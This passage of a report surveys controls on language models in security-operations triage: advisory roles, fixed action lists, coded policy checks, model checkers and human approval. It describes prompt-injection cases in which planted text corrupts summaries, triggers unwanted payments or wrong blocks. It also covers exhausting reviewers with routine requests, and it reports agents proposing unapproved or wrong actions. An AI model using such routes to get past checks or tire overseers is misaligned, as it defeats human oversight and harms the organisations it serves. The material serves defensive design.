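*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisory system for university networks. Many people on a campus may share one network address, so a hasty block can cut off a whole computer room. Fixed rules therefore set each alert's severity and choose a playbook (a prepared list of response steps) before the software calls the model. The software also looks up a stored record for that type of alert, which contains investigation steps and instructions for undoing the response. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters then receives the alert and the record and writes an analysis.

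The model's analysis cannot change the severity, the playbook or the firewall. Code checks each field of the answer and replaces unsupported values with those from the rules or the record. For the most severe alerts, the system may respond before it calls the model, so a bad analysis comes too late to affect the response. For medium alerts, a bad analysis can mislead the administrator, who reads it before approving or rejecting a response.

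In 30 test cases at and around the thresholds, the rules always gave the expected severity and playbook. This shows that the code follows its decision table but, as Huynh and colleagues point out, not whether the thresholds are sensible. All the alerts were simulated.

Limiting the model to an advisory role also doesn't reduce the time its calls take. The system allows only one active model request at a time, and it kept to this limit when eight medium alerts arrived together. Processing them took 307 seconds, and one request waited almost two minutes. In a separate test without the model, the queue handled 100 alerts in 14 seconds, but at the rate measured with the model, 100 alerts would take over an hour.

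The most useful experiment, by Huynh and colleagues, tested whether the model call was needed. They ran ten invented alerts three times each using only the rules and stored records, then repeated the runs with the model added. All 30 results without the model met the automatic criteria for a valid analysis, compared with only 18 of 30 with the model, even though code had corrected the model's output in every run. The model also added 37.6 seconds per alert.

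The test favoured the version without a model, because the alerts were of known types and answers scored higher when they matched predefined ones. No analyst judged whether the model's text was more helpful, and a larger model would probably make fewer formal errors. Still, the result supports the researchers' advice to use stored records by default and save the model for unfamiliar alerts, scattered evidence or incidents that span several alerts. An invocation gate could enforce this by refusing a request to explain an alert whenever a stored explanation exists.

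The model's advice can also do harm by misleading an analyst. If an attacker plants text that corrupts the model's summary, an analyst who trusts the summary may close the alert. Displaying the rule-based severity above the summary would at least give the analyst a rating that the planted text could not change.

### A fixed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* gives the model more influence. The model may propose blocking an address, stopping a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user account or running a prepared script. It supplies the action's name and an argument, such as the address to block, but never writes a command.

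Ordinary code turns the proposal into a command. It first checks that the action is on the list and that the argument has the right form, for example that an address is valid and has nothing after it. It then inserts the argument into a template for the machine's operating system. Before running the command, it checks that the command uses a permitted program and contains no suspicious characters. The software also limits the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target.

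The researchers tried this on three simulated attacks, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions:

| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 blocks of an address | right action, right address |
| Intruder running commands through a remote shell | 1 stopped process | right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 blocks of an address | wrong action; disabling the account was the expected one |

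The model got 36 of 41 proposals right, but all 36 were the same response to one attack. It answered correctly when one of the password-guessing alerts contained planted text, but one case is too little evidence to show how well the action list resists attacks. The study's larger attack test measured the guardrail filters around the model instead.

None of the 41 actions took place, because the researchers had set the system to wait for manual approval. According to the study, the check on arguments would have stopped the proposal with the wrong target, because that target was not in the form of a process number. The check could not have stopped a proposal that gave the number of the wrong process.

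The model can still choose the wrong action from a fixed list, as the four wrong blocks show. If an intruder has a working password, blocking one address leaves the account usable from any other. The ticket would also record a completed response, so an analyst might think the problem was solved. The block passes the check because the action is permitted and the address is valid. The study counts the error as contained, but only in the sense that the model chose a listed action. Some listed actions can do serious damage when applied to the wrong target, such as deleting a file that investigators need or disabling the account of the administrator on duty.

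Code can catch some of these errors if it checks more than the argument's format. Huynh and colleagues keep a list of protected addresses that the system must never block. The software checks this list when the alert arrives and again immediately before a response, in case somebody has added the address in the meantime. Every block also has a time limit, so a mistaken block that gets past these checks eventually expires.

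A short list also limits what the model can usefully do. The actions in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* are mostly for containing an attack, so installing a missing update or restoring an earlier configuration would need a longer list or a person.

### Checking a whole response plan

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on the case. Restoring an infected server from a backup is normal, but doing it before anyone has copied the evidence may ruin the investigation. An action check is code that tests a proposed action against such conditions before the action runs.

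*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested a check of this kind on 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC. Two models wrote a response plan for each incident, once with the company-style rules in the prompt and once without. The plans could include five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing connection and restore a machine. Isolating or restoring a machine needed approval. The table shows the share of plans that broke at least one rule.

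| Model | Rules not in the prompt | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model much worse and the other slightly better, and the study doesn't establish why. Neither model proposed anything outside the fixed list of five actions, so a check against that list alone would have accepted every plan.

The check removed 466 unapproved actions, of which 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations. Barbieri and colleagues report that no plan lost a step that the analysts had also taken in that incident. The plans seem to have had little chance of failing this test, because the models proposed exactly 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts had not carried out. The check therefore appears to have removed only steps missing from the analysts' records.

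The analysts' score of no violations in 200 incidents also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers had no approval logs. They inferred approval for isolations from how they translated the analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions, and those tasks included no restorations.

An unapproved action in a plan may also not be a violation, since an analyst reads the plan before anything happens and could ask for approval then. Barbieri and colleagues tested a version that marks such actions for approval instead of removing them, which preserves the model's suggestions but gives people more to review. Two other rules, on mandatory containment and on saving evidence before a restoration, never applied to these incidents, so the main results don't measure how well the check repairs missing or badly ordered steps.

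### Checking each action against the records

Whether an action needs a separate check depends on what the tool itself rejects. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline's customer-service agent whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. A SIEM that accepts every well-formed request to close an alert creates the same risk.

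The researchers added four checks in ordinary code that read the booking records before each change. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow. With the checks, GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of its runs correctly, up from 29.6%. A larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. After a blocked cancellation, the agent could often still find a permitted way to finish the task. In one task, the customer lies about the booking. Agents with the checks solved it in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the checks used the booking record instead of the customer's claims.

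Extra checks did not help where the tools already enforced the rules, as in a retail version of the test. A team should therefore first find out which requests its ticket system, firewall and SIEM already reject.

Some checks were inaccurate even though they were written in code. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. All 161 blocks by the cancellation check were justified, but only 2 of the 42 by a baggage check were. Of the five checks they examined this way, the cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Such an audit is worth repeating in a SOC, because a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time and can look consistent in the logs.

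These checks also fail open, meaning that an action goes ahead if its check breaks, so a programming mistake cannot block legitimate work. This may suit an airline that can rebook a passenger. A SOC can choose whether to fail open or closed for each action, as it can for each check in a gate. If the check on closing alerts breaks and the action is refused, an analyst loses a few minutes. If the check on isolating machines breaks, refusing may leave an intruder active and allowing may shut down a healthy server, so a person should decide.

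A missing fact can have the same effect as a crash, depending on how the rule is worded. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes prohibitions from preconditions. Suppose the list of company machines has no entry for a new server. The prohibition "do not isolate critical machines" lets the system isolate the server, since nothing marks it as critical, while the precondition "isolate only machines marked as non-critical" blocks the action. Preconditions are therefore safer wherever refusing an action does little harm.

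### Code or a second model as the checker

Yu and colleagues built a program in which a language model drafts such rules once from a written policy, and ordinary code then applies them to each action. The drafts needed checking too, because 29 of the 79 rules drafted for the airline policy could not work as written. A retail rule that customers must identify themselves before any action also blocked the lookups that identify them. A SOC policy to "save evidence before any other step" could likewise block the saving of evidence.

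Code finds many of these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools. With the corrected rules, the share of changes that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made a third as many changes as before but did not complete fewer tasks.

A second language model could judge each action instead, by reading the policy and the conversation. Yu and colleagues built one, following a published design, and ran it on the same airline tasks:

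| | Rules in code | Model as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, average over five runs | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Extra model calls in 250 runs | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per run | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either checker. The difference in cost is clear. When the researchers replaced the checking model with a smaller one on their own hardware, the share of tasks completed in all five runs fell to 16.0%. This matters for a SOC that can't send its logs to a provider and is limited to models it can run itself.

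Rules in code still permit harmful actions that fit the policy. In a banking test, planted text contained instructions for the agent to send money to an attacker. The rules blocked every payment to the attacker, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent an unwanted payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. Similarly, planted text in a SOC could get the model to block a supplier's address, where both the action and the address would be valid.

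A stricter rule might accept only addresses that an analyst has named. When Yu and colleagues tested this kind of rule with workplace chat, the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many legitimate tasks required the agent to act on names it had found by reading, and incident response usually requires this too.

### Asking a person

When coded rules cannot determine whether to allow an action, the system usually asks a person to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems ask users to approve actions while the agent works, and that this places a heavier burden on people than any other control it examined.

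People respond to this burden by switching the control off or ceasing to read the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

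A good approval request describes the effect of the action. "Block 203.0.113.7" is hard to judge, but "block 203.0.113.7 for one hour; 400 students share this address" gives the administrator a reason to hesitate. Code should fetch these facts from the company's records, because if the model writes the request, text that an attacker planted in the logs may influence what the approver reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit both harmless-looking summaries and tired reviewers.

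Even clear requests stop helping if there are too many. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse with each one:

`reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)`

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and only a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen to be hard to judge. A language model and some fixed rules scored each action's risk, and the simulation varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer. The last two columns show how many of the dangerous actions got through.

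| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Missed at the best share | Missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, sending everything to a person was less safe than letting about a third of the actions through without review. This result follows from an assumption about how reviewers tire, which Turan did not test on people. The miss rates are high partly because the risk scores were poor on this difficult set. A SOC therefore can't use the table to decide what share to review, but the table does show why having a person approve everything may not be the most cautious policy. An attacker who can trigger many routine requests could also tire the reviewer before a harmful one arrives.

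The figures in *SOCpilot* suggest that requests for human review might build up quickly. If the check had passed the 466 unapproved actions to people, it would have created about 58 requests for every 100 plans. Under Turan's formula, a single reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handled all 58 in one shift would have only a 34% chance of catching a dangerous action in the last request.

A team can reduce the number of approval requests by deciding routine cases in code. A rule can refuse the kinds of request that are always denied. A block that expires after an hour may not need approval, unless the address is on the protected list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a submission in which Microsoft argues for asking people only about uncertain actions and those with a greater impact. This depends on the impact rating being right, since nobody reviews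 an action wrongly rated as minor.

Teams can also watch for signs that approval has become a habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving the same share of requests. Faster reviews may also come from experience, so a team could add a few test requests with an obviously wrong target and count how many of them reviewers approve. The test requests must not be able to run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overload can persist unnoticed long before it causes a visible failure, so there is good reason to run these tests before anything goes wrong.

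### Closing an alert is an action

The action lists in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* and *SOCpilot* both omit closing an alert. If a pipeline adopts either list but lets the model's verdict set an alert's status, the decision to close an alert, the most consequential in triage, is not checked against the list.

A wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than a wrong block, because nobody complains about an alert they never saw. The risk is easy to overlook because closing an alert only changes a field in a database, without stopping a machine or cutting off a user's access.

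Other choices by the model can have the same effect as closing an alert. The model might lower the alert's severity until it falls outside the part of the queue that analysts read, or merge it with an incident that is already closed. In the design by Gazani and colleagues, one of the model's four choices is to do nothing, which in effect closes the alert if no one looks at it afterwards. A policy should therefore define closing as any choice after which neither a person nor a fixed rule will examine the alert.

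Once closing counts as an action, the same limits apply to it. An adviser can't close alerts at all. On a fixed list, "close alert" can be an action that requires an alert number and a reason from a short list. An action check can then set conditions, as in this invented example:

```
close an alert only if
    its reason is on the list of harmless causes
    a record the model cannot edit confirms the reason
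    its risk score is below 0.9
    no other open alert concerns the same server or account
```

Suppose the model classifies the failed logins as a planned security test. The code checks for an approved test of that server at that time. If it finds none, the alert stays open, however convincing the model's explanation is. All four conditions must be met before the alert can close, so missing information also leaves it open. Canale's limits on the alerts a model may close rely on the risk score and the model's stated confidence, and do not require outside confirmation.

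The model contributes less as the check that confirms its answer gets stronger. If code can look up planned tests, it can do so for every burst of failed logins and close the matching alerts without calling the model. The model becomes useful when there are many possible harmless causes and it can suggest which record to check. A wrong suggestion then results in one failed lookup.

### What each limit prevents

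All the limits in this section take effect after the model has read the text and the team has paid for the call. Only an invocation gate can prevent that exposure and expense. The table assumes that each limit works as designed and that the pipeline treats closing an alert as an action.

| Problem | Invocation gate | Advisory role | Fixed action list | Action check | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
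| Data exposed to a provider | prevented for refused calls | not prevented | not prevented | not prevented | not prevented |
| Cost of model calls | avoided for refused calls | not reduced | not reduced | not reduced; a model as checker adds calls | not reduced; adds staff time |
| Bad advice | prevented only by refusing the call | not prevented | not prevented if the model also writes explanations | not prevented | not prevented; may mislead the approver |
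| Wrongly closed alert | prevented for refused calls if the alert stays open | prevented unless a person follows bad advice | prevented if closing is not on the list | prevented if the check has the facts it needs | prevented if the reviewer notices the error |
| Harmful action | prevented only by refusing the call | prevented unless a person follows bad advice | limited to listed actions, which can still be wrong | prevented if a rule covers the case | prevented if the reviewer notices the error |
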